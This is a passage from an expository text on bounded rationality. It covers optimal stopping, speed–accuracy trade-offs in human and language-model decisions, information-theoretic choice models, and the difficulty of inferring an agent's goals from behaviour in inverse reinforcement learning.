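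The algorithm's *performance profile* gives the expected quality of its answer for each running time. A designer can estimate the profile by running the algorithm on many typical problems, without any theory of why it improves. If *Q*(*t*) is the expected utility of the answer after time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the cost of that time, the agent should choose the *t* that maximises

*Q*(*t*) − *C*(*t*).

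When each additional moment of deliberation improves the decision less than the last, but the delay causes the same loss of utility each time, the agent should stop as soon as the next improvement is worth less than that loss.

The majority sampler's accuracies form a profile. Suppose a correct choice has a utility of 1 and each sample reduces utility by 0.02. Going from three samples to five adds 0.053 to expected utility through better accuracy and subtracts 0.04 for the extra samples, so it is worthwhile. Going from five to seven adds only 0.037 and again subtracts 0.04, so the agent should stop at five, where its net expected utility is 0.737.

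But a profile is an average over many problems, and the agent can often tell how well it is doing on the current one. If the first three samples agree, it has less reason to continue than if they are split. To use this information, the agent needs a profile that gives the chances of further improvement for each state it might have reached, as well as for each running time. For the sampler, the relevant state is the lead. If it waits for a lead of three instead of drawing five samples, it gets 0.799 after the deduction for sampling. Monitoring helps here because keeping count takes no extra time. In a harder problem, checking progress may take time, and the agent would have to decide how often to check.

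The same problem arises for language models that write out their reasoning before answering, since every extra token (a word or part of a word) takes time and computing power. *CODA* (2026) treats the probability of a correct answer as a function of the number of tokens, and recommends stopping when a few more would add too little to justify the extra computation. According to *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), models generated about half their reasoning tokens after their answer had changed for the last time, although this can be established only afterwards. One way to limit reasoning is to choose a budget in advance. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model to begin by choosing between no reasoning, brief reasoning and extended reasoning. Its responses became 41% shorter, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics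 problems fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. Another way is to monitor progress. *Settle* (2026) reports that a model trained to decide when to stop used 39.9% fewer tokens and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. Its accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 87.7% for the original model under a fixed limit that led it to use slightly more tokens. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a second threshold, at which the model stops working on problems it seems unable to solve.

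### Which level does a stopping rule belong to?

The rule "stop when one option is four samples ahead" describes the agent at the algorithmic level, but we found the number four by maximising expected utility. Of all the rules the agent could follow, this one yields the most correct choices per unit of time when acting takes as long as drawing 100 samples. The agent still picks the wrong option about 3% of the time. As in bounded optimality, we maximised over whole policies, which here specify both when to stop and which option to take.

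At the computational level, the agent's problem has therefore changed from just finding the better option to getting as much as possible from a series of choices, given how fast information arrives and how much time is worth. In Wald's test and the drift-diffusion model, that information might come from the world, as it does for someone watching dots, but in *One and Done?* it comes from the agent's own imagination. The time each sample takes then depends on how the agent thinks, which Marr would have left to the lower levels. So the problem depends partly on the procedure meant to solve it, since an agent that imagined outcomes faster would face a different problem.

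The results of Bogacz and colleagues belong to all three levels. The curve relating decision time to error rate is at the computational level, because it follows from maximising the reward rate and contains no threshold. The equation for accumulating evidence describes a procedure, and Bogacz and colleagues also ask which networks of neurons could carry it out. In one network, two groups of neurons each collect evidence for one option and inhibit each other. This network comes close to the drift-diffusion model if the inhibition is strong and equals the rate at which the neurons' activity decays. If the groups race to a threshold without affecting each other, the network takes longer to reach the same accuracy.

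An optimal stopping rule can help us understand an agent even if the agent doesn't follow it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about ideal solutions in general, and suggests using departures from them to identify behaviour that needs an explanation at another level. For example, an agent that always draws one sample when it should wait for a lead of four makes 69.3 correct choices in the time it could have made 88.5. We can calculate this loss with expected utility theory, but we have to study the agent's procedure to find out why it stops so soon.

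## How well do people trade speed against accuracy?

To judge how well someone trades speed against accuracy, we need to know how accurate they would have been at other speeds. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, measured this for 16 students. The students had to touch a green disc, 7 millimetres in radius, that appeared at an unpredictable place on a screen. In a training session, they earned five cents for each hit within a time limit and lost 35 cents if they didn't touch the screen in time. The limits ranged from 400 milliseconds to a second, which let the researchers estimate how each student's chance of a hit rose with the time taken.

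The main session had no time limit, but the disc lost value from the moment it appeared, and a shrinking bar showed how much was left. In slow blocks, the value fell from 100 points (five cents) to zero in one second. In fast blocks, it fell from 100 points to zero in 770 milliseconds for half the students, and from 200 points to zero in 606 milliseconds for the others.

Suppose a student never hits the disc in under 250 milliseconds, and her chance of hitting it after *t* milliseconds is 1 − e^(−(*t* − 250)/100). In a slow block, a touch after 350 milliseconds has a 63% chance of hitting and earns 65 points if it hits, so it earns 41 points on average. A touch after 550 milliseconds earns 43 on average. The best time is about 440 milliseconds, which earns an average of 47.6.

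Dean and colleagues calculated the best time for each student in this way and compared what the student earned with the most he or she could have expected to earn. For 13 of the 16, the difference was not statistically significant at either speed. The students were usually a little too slow. In the first group, they were late by an average of 23 milliseconds in slow blocks and 35 in fast ones. Across both groups, students lost about 1.9 points per trial, or a tenth of a cent, by being late.

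Earnings are a weak test of timing here, because they hardly change near the best time. In the example, being 23 milliseconds late loses only 0.3 points. The students' timing is better evidence that they took their own abilities into account. Those whose best time was later did touch the screen later, and they sped up in fast blocks by about as much as the calculation predicted.

Dean and colleagues suggest two reasons for the slight slowness. The students may have been averse to risk, since a slower movement is more likely to earn something, or they may have given up a little money to avoid the effort of moving fast. Risk aversion seems less likely, because each student's pay depended on the total from 240 trials, so one miss made little difference to it. A student would have to consider each trial almost in isolation to worry about its risk. An experimenter could separate the two explanations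 by having people press a button to stop a moving pointer on the screen, which would remove most of the effort but keep the risk.

### Judging moving dots

In most tests of perceptual judgement, the penalty for taking longer is harder to see, because a slow answer earns as much as a quick one but delays the next trial. The usual benchmark is the threshold in the drift-diffusion model that maximises the reward rate, the number of correct answers per second.

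Simen, Contreras and colleagues (2009), in *Reward rate optimization in two-alternative decision making*, rewarded people for correctly judging whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. According to *Learning to maximize reward rate*, each block in their first experiment lasted four minutes, so answering faster gave people more chances to earn. The delay before the next trial was half a second, one second or two seconds. Participants were close to the best threshold with the longest delay and too cautious with the shorter ones.

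In *Acquisition of decision making criteria* (Balci, Simen and colleagues, 2011), participants came close to the optimum when the dots were easy to judge, but were too cautious when they were hard. An agent that maximises its reward rate would spend little time on very hard trials. With practice, participants' thresholds moved closer to the optimum.

Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed-accuracy tradeoff that maximizes reward rate?*, also found that people were on average slower and more accurate than the theory predicts. But the 30–50% of participants who earned the most matched all its predictions. This shows that some people can find the best threshold, though selecting the top earners makes this result more likely, because a good threshold helps people earn more.

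Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, suspected that people looked too cautious because most experiments ran so fast. The table illustrates their point using the drift-diffusion model from the last section, with drift and noise set to 1.

| Time per trial not spent deciding | Best threshold | Error rate at best threshold | Correct answers per minute at best threshold | Correct answers per minute at a threshold of 0.65 | Correct answers per minute when guessing |
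|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.22 | 39% | 66.6 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 second | 0.40 | 31% | 35.9 | 34.3 | 30.0 |
| 2 seconds | 0.65 | 21% | 19.9 | 19.9 | 15.0 |

In the fastest version, an ideal participant gets almost 40% of answers wrong, and a participant who keeps the threshold that is best for the slowest version does worse than one who guesses. Participants in an experiment like this can be far too cautious but only slightly too hasty.

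Evans and colleagues therefore penalised errors by making participants wait 2.6 seconds for the next trial after a wrong answer, compared with 0.8 seconds after a correct one. They asked 80 psychology students to earn as many points per minute as they could over 1,200 trials, with one point for each correct answer. The students were too cautious at first, but from about halfway through, their average threshold was close to the best one.

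Individuals differed widely around this average. Of the 79 students in the analysis, 24 were best described as too cautious, 24 as too hasty and 21 as optimal. The other 10 fitted none of these descriptions well. So the experiment undermines the claim that people are cautious by nature, but it doesn't show that most people find the optimum. Evans and colleagues also point out that the group wasn't too hasty on average, even though they had tried to make the best strategy very cautious. People may have a preferred balance of speed and accuracy that happened to suit this task.

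Many experimenters have preferred blocks of fixed duration to blocks with a fixed number of trials, because when the number of trials is fixed, participants collect the most points by being extremely careful, even though this lowers their points per minute. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025) compared the two designs in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* and found that people did at least as well with a fixed number of trials. In their first experiment, students given no particular goal averaged 24 correct answers per minute in blocks of 40 trials and 20 in blocks of one minute. When the instructions asked for as many points per minute as possible, the averages were 24 and 23.

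However, Taylor and colleagues excluded 31 of the 133 students in that experiment because they got fewer than 60% of their answers right. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but it may also have removed people who were much too hasty, or even someone who found the dots so hard to judge that answering almost at random was the best strategy.

### Too long on choices that hardly matter

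People who choose between lunches or investments also have to work out how much is at stake while they decide. If they allocate their time well, they should decide faster when one option is much better. In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) asked people to make 27 choices between pairs of rewards available at different times. The researchers' model of optimal time allocation explained 54% of the variation in average decision times.

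Deciding faster when one option is much better is weaker evidence of optimality than it seems. An agent that always waits for the same amount of evidence will also decide faster in these cases, because the evidence accumulates faster. To tell whether people are choosing optimally or following this fixed rule, we have to check whether they abandon near ties soon enough.

A 2016 experiment suggests that people trade speed against accuracy poorly. Participants spent too long on choices where the better option was only slightly better, and didn't respond to incentives to spend their time where more was at stake. They divided their time better when the experimenters cut off decisions that were taking too long, which couldn't have happened if they had already been dividing it in the best way.

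*Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs* reports two experiments in which participants chose between lotteries. The researchers varied the cost of time and what participants knew beforehand about the difference in utility between the lotteries. Participants took the cost of time into account, but they stopped deliberating too late when they didn't know how large the difference was. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that an agent in that position should require a smaller and smaller lead for one option as time passes.

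In *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) also studied choices between lotteries, and reduced participants' payoffs for each second they spent deciding. As the theory predicts, participants chose faster and made more mistakes when time cost more, where a mistake is a choice that conflicts with the preferences the researchers estimated from all of that participant's choices. Participants' aversion to risk didn't change significantly.

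Like earlier researchers, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij found that people spent longer on near ties and that slow choices were more often wrong. Hard choices both take longer and produce more mistakes, so neither finding shows that thinking is useless or that people are irrational. To remove the effect of difficulty, the researchers used their random assignment of the cost of time, which affected how long people thought but was unrelated to how hard their choices were. Comparing people with different costs showed that more time strongly reduced mistakes.

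They also show that it can be rational to spend longer on a near tie. Choosing correctly brings a smaller benefit, but an extra second may raise the chance of a correct choice by more. Which effect is larger depends on the problem, so the finding that people slow down for near ties is compatible with rational behaviour. Showing that people slow down too much requires a more demanding test, such as the cut-off.

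### Risky choices against the clock

If people estimate expected utility by imagining outcomes, a time limit should change which risks they take. *Sample-based Variant of Expected Utility Explains Effects of Time Pressure* tested this on 100 people recruited online, whose bonus depended on how their choices turned out. On each of 120 trials, they had either 1.5 or 5 seconds to think before choosing between a guaranteed amount and a gamble. The researchers excluded 28 people, mostly because they too often chose the worse option on 12 trials where one option was far better.

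When participants had five seconds to choose, they showed the fourfold pattern of attitudes to risk. When they had 1.5 seconds, probability affected their choices less, and they tended to take certain gains and gamble on losses. People who were slower at a separate symbol-matching task also showed less of the fourfold pattern. The researchers had used the sampling model described earlier to predict the effect of time pressure, assuming that people imagine one outcome under severe time pressure and two otherwise.

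This supports the model's account of how people choose, but it doesn't test how well they trade speed against accuracy. Participants couldn't decide how long to think, because they had to answer within a second of a signal. And except on the 12 trials used as checks, both options had the same expected value, so neither pattern of choices reduced anyone's average earnings.

Other experiments have found different effects of time pressure. *Keep your budget together!* also found that a limit of about a second made people take more risks with losses and fewer with gains, but it lists studies that found no effect or the opposite one. Some of those studies gave people up to a minute, so the pressure was not severe. In *Tempus Fugit*, time pressure had no effect on attitudes to gains and made people more averse to risking losses. Another pair of studies found that it made choices less consistent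 without systematically changing risk preferences. If time pressure mainly adds random errors, an experimenter can mistake those errors for a change in risk preferences, because someone who chooses at random between a safe option and a gamble will gamble half the time.

### Effort, exploration and animals

More recent experiments have tested whether people adjust other kinds of mental work to its benefits and drawbacks. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* (2021) varied the reward for correct answers and the penalty for errors in a task that required mental control. Larger rewards made people gather evidence faster and require less of it before answering, while larger penalties made them require more. A model that maximises the reward rate minus a term for mental effort predicts both effects.

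In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (2022), 99 people could earn a bonus of up to $4 by choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs they had to learn. Without time pressure, they took longer to choose options they knew less about. Under time pressure, uncertainty influenced them less and they repeated earlier choices more often. This makes sense if reasoning about uncertainty takes time.

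Both experiments show that people respond in the right direction, but not that they respond by the right amount. The same is true of Hausfeld and Resnjanskij's finding that people speed up when time costs more. Someone who always thinks for twice as long as she should will still speed up when the cost rises.

Comparisons with animals don't show that monkeys are better than people at weighing speed against accuracy, though animals sometimes appear to do better. In one experiment, monkeys learned before each trial which of two answers would bring the larger reward if correct, and they collected over 98% of the maximum possible reward. The experiment measured how well they favoured the answer with the larger reward when the evidence was unclear, which is easier to get nearly right than deciding when to stop. Taylor and colleagues note that studies of primates, which commonly use blocks of fixed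 length, have often concluded that the animals are near-optimal. But laboratory monkeys usually practise far longer than human volunteers, and they work for food or drink rather than points.

### Why are people too cautious?

Lieder and Griffiths cite evidence that people are near-optimal at perception and movement under natural conditions, but that their judgements and decisions often violate the axioms. The timing experiments only partly fit this pattern, because judging dots is a perceptual task and people are often too slow at it. People do best when they can see how much they lose with each moment of delay and have practised, as in the pointing task. They do worst when the best strategy is close to guessing, or when they have to realise that a choice isn't worth more thought.

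Someone who takes too long may be making a mistake, but she may also care about being right for its own sake, or face costs and benefits that the experimenter has overlooked. The effect of practice suggests that mistakes are part of the explanation. Evans and colleagues report that, in earlier work, guidance about how to earn more brought people closer to the optimum. That would happen if people hadn't known how much they could gain by hurrying, but the guidance may also have persuaded them to adopt the experimenter's goal.

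Bogacz, Hu and colleagues suggest that people may be allowing for their own poor sense of time. In the slowest version of the task in the table, setting the threshold 0.5 too high loses 1.3 correct answers per minute, while setting it 0.5 too low loses 2.8. A participant who can't tell exactly where the best threshold is should therefore aim a little high. If this explanation is right, her caution is the best response to her poor sense of time, which the benchmark leaves out.

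Many researchers think people maximise a mixture of reward rate and accuracy, a possibility raised in *Of monkeys and men*. *A plastic corticostriatal circuit model of adaptation in perceptual decision making* defines a *subjective reward rate*, which gives extra weight to speed or accuracy depending on the person's preference. This explanation can fit almost any amount of caution unless the weight estimated in one condition also has to predict behaviour in another.

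For example, suppose a participant uses a threshold of 1 in the slowest version of the task, where 0.65 would earn the most. A threshold of 1 is best for her if each error bothers her as much as losing 64% of the reward for a correct answer. With the same dislike of errors, she should lower her threshold to 0.49 in the fastest version and get 27% of her answers wrong. If she keeps it at 1 and gets only 12% wrong, her dislike of errors doesn't explain her caution.

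It is harder to rule out that people are trying to avoid something the experimenter has overlooked, especially when nobody is paid. In *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, participants received no explicit reward, so the researchers assumed that each correct answer gave them an internal reward of one. *Time-varying decision boundaries* points out that many experimenters ask people to be as fast and accurate as possible, which leaves it unclear what a participant is trying to maximise. If she follows that instruction by being careful, her caution doesn't show that she tried to maximise reward rate and failed.

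Experimenters can reduce this uncertainty by making time and errors count towards a single total. *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* (2026) reports a task in which participants had 600 steps per block, which they used up as they gathered evidence. They earned coins for correct answers, lost either coins or steps for errors, and received a bonus in proportion to their coins. Because the number of steps was fixed, participants collected the most coins by maximising their reward rate. They changed how much evidence they demanded when the rewards and penalties changed. *Ongoing, rational calibration of reward-driven perceptual biases* scored monkeys on both reward per second and reward per trial, so that an animal pursuing one wouldn't be judged only on the other.

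The cut-off that improved people's use of time could also help to distinguish a mistake from a preference. Participants could try the task with and without the cut-off, see what they earned each way, and then choose which version to continue with. Those who had been misjudging when to stop should choose the cut-off, while those who were willing to give up money to be right should turn it down.

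## Can an observer separate what an agent wants from how well it computes?

An agent's choices depend on both its utilities and its computational limits, so an observer who sees only the choices may find several combinations of the two that fit. For example, when someone takes too long to judge which way dots on a screen are moving, it is hard to tell whether they are making a mistake or just care about being right.

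### Softmax choice and information costs

Many models of imperfect agents use *softmax choice*, in which the agent chooses at random and an option's probability rises exponentially with its utility. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive this rule from a trade-off. Their agent starts with a default policy, which takes option *x* with probability Q(*x*) if the agent doesn't deliberate at all. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P(*x*). The agent picks the P that maximises

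Σ P(*x*) × U(*x*) − (1/α) × Σ P(*x*) × log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the *information cost*, which is zero if the agent keeps to its default and grows as the agent departs from it. α is the agent's *precision*. The higher α is, the less utility the agent gives up for a given departure.

The logarithm comes from treating deliberation as a search in which the agent draws options at random until it hits a target. Ortega and colleagues require the measure of effort to rise as the chance of a hit falls and to add up when the agent searches in stages, and only a logarithm does both. For example, finding a target that makes up an eighth of the options takes eight draws on average, and should count as the same effort as halving the options three times.

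To find the best policy, let Z be the sum of Q(*x*) × e^(αU(*x*)) over all the options, and let

P\*(*x*) = Q(*x*) × e^(αU(*x*)) / Z.

Then αU(*x*) equals log(P\*(*x*)/Q(*x*)) + log Z. Substituting this into the agent's objective gives

(1/α) × [log Z − Σ P(*x*) × log(P(*x*)/P\*(*x*))].

The sum that remains is zero when P equals P\* and positive otherwise, so P\* is the best policy. If the default gives all options the same probability, P\* is softmax choice.

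Suppose the agent has a precision of 1 and chooses between option A, with an expected utility of 5, and option B, with 3.6. If its default is to toss a coin, it takes A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or 80%. It can choose this way without calculating the formula. It draws an option from its default policy, always accepts A, accepts B with probability e^(−1.4), or 25%, and draws again if it rejects B. This takes 1.6 draws on average.

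We can describe this agent either as a noisy maximiser of utility that makes a mistake one time in five, or as an exact maximiser of utility minus information cost that makes no mistakes. Ortega and colleagues point out that the agent may have been trying to maximise utility alone until something interrupted it, even though an outside observer would see an agent that seems to have traded utility against deliberation on purpose.

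Other agents also take A 80% of the time.

| Utility of A | Utility of B | Precision | Default probability of A | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3.6 | 5 | 1 | 94.3% | 80% |

The second agent has twice the first agent's utilities and half its precision. The formula depends only on the product of utility and precision, so choices between these options cannot distinguish the two agents. This is fairly harmless, because the unit of utility is arbitrary and both agents rank A above B. The other two rows are more troubling, because the third agent is indifferent between A and B, and the fourth prefers B but has a strong habit of taking A.

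### Policy compression

An observer who can assume any default policy can explain almost any behaviour. In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, Gottwald and Braun (2018) narrow the choice by deriving the best default for an agent that faces many situations, which is to take each action as often as the agent takes it overall. With this default, the average amount of information the agent must process equals the mutual information between situations and actions, which measures how much someone could learn about the situation from the agent's action.

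Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, call this quantity *policy complexity*. *Policy compression* means accepting a lower reward in return for a less complex policy. Suppose someone sees one of three equally common pictures and must press one of three keys. The first key is correct for the first two pictures, and the second key is correct for the third. Always pressing the first key has a complexity of zero and is right two-thirds of the time. A perfect policy has a complexity of 0.92 bits. An agent limited to less than 0.92 bits will make most of its mistakes on the third picture, by pressing the first key. An ordinary softmax agent would press the two wrong keys equally often.

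In an experiment by Lai and Gershman, 200 people learned by trial and error which keys earned points. Their choices were biased towards the keys they pressed most often overall. Under time pressure, their policies became less complex and the bias grew.

An observer who saw only how people respond to the third picture might conclude that they like the first key better than the third key. Their responses to all three pictures make an effort-saving habit a more plausible explanation. Similarly, the table's description of the fourth agent is credible only if the agent takes A about 94% of the time across all the situations it faces. This argument assumes that the agent has found the best default, which an agent new to the task may not have.

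### Planners and rewards

So far, the agents have differed only in their utilities, precision and defaults. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow for limits and biases of any kind. They study *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system tries to infer a person's reward function from her behaviour. The reward function gives the utility of each action in each state. A *planner* is any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. The observer must split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

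Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, so she would learn nothing more by watching. She still can't rule out any reward function, because for any policy there is a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose an agent always takes A. Mindermann and Armstrong's method gives three extreme ways of splitting its policy:

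- The agent cares about nothing, and its planner takes A regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking A and 0 for taking B, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The agent gets −1 for taking A and 0 for taking B, and its planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

The second split resembles the earlier recipe for making any agent an expected utility maximiser. The third describes a perfect minimiser, which always does what it likes least. We can reverse the agent's wants and its success at achieving them in any other split too, without changing its behaviour. For example, a shopkeeper who wants her customers happy and usually succeeds behaves exactly like one who wants them miserable and usually fails.

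A helper who picks the wrong split could do great harm. Mindermann and Armstrong use a result by Tom Everitt and others, which implies that for any policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its payoff loss at least half the worst possible loss. If the worst possible loss is 10, no policy can guarantee a loss below 5.

The choice of split also determines what counts as manipulation. Two splits can both predict that someone will buy a product after seeing an advertisement, but one implies that she now wants the product, while the other implies that her wants are unchanged and the advertisement has overridden her judgement.

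### Why the simplest split doesn't help

Scientists often face many hypotheses that fit the data, and prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a split by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any split contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives what the agent does. So no split can be much simpler than the policy. The three extreme splits are only slightly more complex than the policy, since each can be built from it with a few extra instructions. For example, suppose the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long, recovering the policy from a split takes 100 bits, and building an extreme split from the policy takes 200. Then every split needs at least 999,900 bits and the extreme ones need at most 1,000,200, so the extreme splits are at most 300 bits longer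 than the simplest split.

Reversing a split only adds two minus signs, so the reversed split is about as simple as the original. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether the shopkeeper wants happy customers or miserable ones.

These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the correct split as a single symbol, but they would already have to know the correct split.

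Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the split people would consider correct is more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to specify how far each of the agent's choices departs from what the agent wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A correct split would have to include the size of this effect for each product and person. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person from day to day. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, and someone may yet find a simple theory of human error, but the argument about reversed splits doesn't depend on it.

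Counting running time as well as length would not exclude the extreme splits. A simple version of the perfect maximiser is slow, because it must run the whole policy once for every available action to find the one with the highest reward. But the appendices to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describe a planner that detects when a reward function merely encodes a policy, and runs that policy once. This takes barely longer than running the policy alone.

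Resource rationality might narrow the set of candidate planners, since it predicts which errors an agent with given limits should make. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that many biases might be optimal in some ancestral environment. But they think calculating this would be extremely difficult and would depend on the false assumption that people have the same goals as evolution.

### What else can the observer use?

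People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and which errors are normal, and hold that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone.

The assumption that agents tend to do what they want rules out the perfect minimiser, and is arguably part of what "want" means. If a route-finding program stores travel times and picks the lowest, nobody would describe it as wanting long journeys and failing to get them. But the assumption doesn't settle whether a smoker who keeps trying to give up wants cigarettes or lacks self-control.

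Softmax choice is a more specific assumption about error, and it can mislead. The agent that picks the option with the highest utility in the most likely state takes B every time, although A has the higher expected utility. An observer who assumed softmax choice would infer that the agent values B more than A.

Even when softmax choice is the right assumption, behaviour in one environment doesn't fix the rewards of an agent that plans ahead. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem. Suppose we know how the environment works and the factor δ by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. Then two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, produce the same policy exactly when

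r₂(*s*, *a*) = r₁(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − δ × E[Φ(*s*′)],

where Φ is some function of the state and E is the average over the next state, *s*′. At each step the agent gains Φ for the state it is in and loses the discounted Φ of the state it is about to enter. The next step's gain cancels that loss, so over the whole future only the Φ of the starting state is left, and the agent can't change that.

More varied observations help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. It also notes that an agent's beliefs are easier to estimate when its rewards can be taken as known, as with a player serving to win a game. Neither point answers Mindermann and Armstrong's objection, because they allow the planner to make any error in any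 environment.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take in new circumstances, given all the descriptions of its beliefs about the world that fit its behaviour. This is a more modest goal than finding the one correct description.

Response times can separate agents whose choices are identical. In the drift-diffusion model, doubling the drift and halving the threshold leaves the error rate at 12% but cuts the mean decision time from 0.76 seconds to 0.19. If stronger preferences produce a faster drift, an observer who times decisions could distinguish an agent with strong preferences that decides hastily from one with weaker preferences that decides carefully.

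Lai and Gershman's model similarly predicts that an action takes longer the more the agent favours it in the current situation compared with its default. The first agent in the table should therefore be slower when it takes A, and the fourth, which takes A from habit, should be slower when it takes B. Lai and Gershman knew which keys earned points, so their experiment doesn't show how well an observer could infer unknown preferences from response times.

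An observer can also vary how long the agent has to think. Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun (2022), in *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, gave 16 people one, three or five seconds to sort panels of symbols into two classes. Two features of the panels were informative and a third was not. With plenty of time, participants weighed several features, but with one second they relied mostly on a single feature. Because the task was the same, the change is evidence about their limits rather than their goals. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025) predicts that shorter deadlines will also make people choose more often an action that does fairly well in every situation.

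This method assumes that the agent's goals don't change with the deadline and that more thinking brings its choices closer to what it wants. Without the second assumption, an agent that chooses A more often after more thought might want to avoid A and be getting worse at it.

Finally, the observer might look inside the agent. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong's appendices, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. She calls. If she wants the money, she must think Bob is probably bluffing. But she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and then she must think he has the tens. An observer who could read her estimate of Bob's hand from her brain, or from her program if she were a machine, would know which she wants.

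The theorem about planners concerns only what an agent does, so it doesn't rule out evidence from the agent's internal states. But researchers have to establish which internal state is the estimate. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, a study of mice that turned a wheel to report where a pattern had appeared, links the complexity of a policy to dopamine responses in the brain. These responses could provide a check on the theory that doesn't come from choices, although the researchers still estimated the mice's precision from their behaviour.

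### Estimating goals and limits together

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe a method that estimates goals and limits at the same time. They assume that the agent runs a particular anytime algorithm and stops after some number of steps, which they call its *inference budget*. The probability of an action is then

Σ P(*b*) × P(action | rewards, *b*),

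where *b* is the budget and the sum runs over all possible budgets. The method looks for the rewards and the distribution of budgets that make the observed actions most probable. This is feasible because an anytime algorithm passes through every smaller budget on its way to the largest, so trying them all takes no longer than trying the largest.

Suppose an agent in a maze heads for an orange star when it can easily find routes to both that star and a blue one, but heads for the blue star when the route to the orange star is just as short but harder to find. A limit on the agent's computation can explain the switch, but softmax choice can't, because each route has the same value as before.

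Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. It recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to wrong estimates of the rewards. But the agents also chose partly at random, so even correct estimates wouldn't have predicted every move. The test conditions were also ideal, because the agents used exactly the algorithm the method assumed.

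They then applied it to 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour and another has to pick it out of three. The budget was the number of times the players reasoned about each other's reasoning. According to the model, the weakest pairs used words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them. But the model predicted which colour the speaker meant only about as accurately as softmax choice did. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the model was right 84.0% of the time and softmax 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the model was right 82.7% of the time and softmax 83.5%.

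In chess, the estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, as expected if they measure how much people think. The model predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% or less for a rival model that varied a different setting of the same search algorithm. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that chess players want to win, and learned how good each position was before estimating the budgets. So the chess results show that we can estimate limits when we know the goal, and only the maze results test whether the method can recover an agent's unknown goals.

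All of this is consistent with Mindermann and Armstrong. The method can separate goals from limits because it assumes a search algorithm, which is a strong assumption about the planner. If people search differently, the method may misclassify the difference as a preference.

### Attributing goals and beliefs to any system

Dennett's intentional stance also starts by assuming that the system is rational. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which goals and beliefs we can attribute to a system when we assume nothing else. As in Mindermann and Armstrong's work, the observer knows exactly how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. An attribution consists of an imaginary environment, which represents the system's beliefs, and a success signal, which represents its goal. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the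 probability of succeeding at least once in the imaginary environment, regardless of what the real environment is like.

McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, any behaviour is optimal. They also prove that an attribution can single out one behaviour as the only optimal one exactly when that behaviour is deterministic. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so if it is optimal, those are too. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which the first departure from it makes success impossible. So we can't identify agents by looking for a special pattern in their behaviour.

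McGregor and colleagues also prove that we can always update the beliefs we attribute to a system by Bayes' rule, provided that we also condition on the system not having succeeded yet. They call this *value-laden filtering*. For example, suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first step. It enters room X if it succeeds and room Y if it fails, but it can't tell the rooms apart. Pressing a red button brings success in X, and pressing a blue button brings success in Y. The system should press the blue button, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. It therefore acts as if it were certain of being in Y. Alternatively, we can use ordinary Bayesian updating if we redescribe the goal so that success can happen only once. The beliefs we attribute to the system therefore depend on how we describe its goal.

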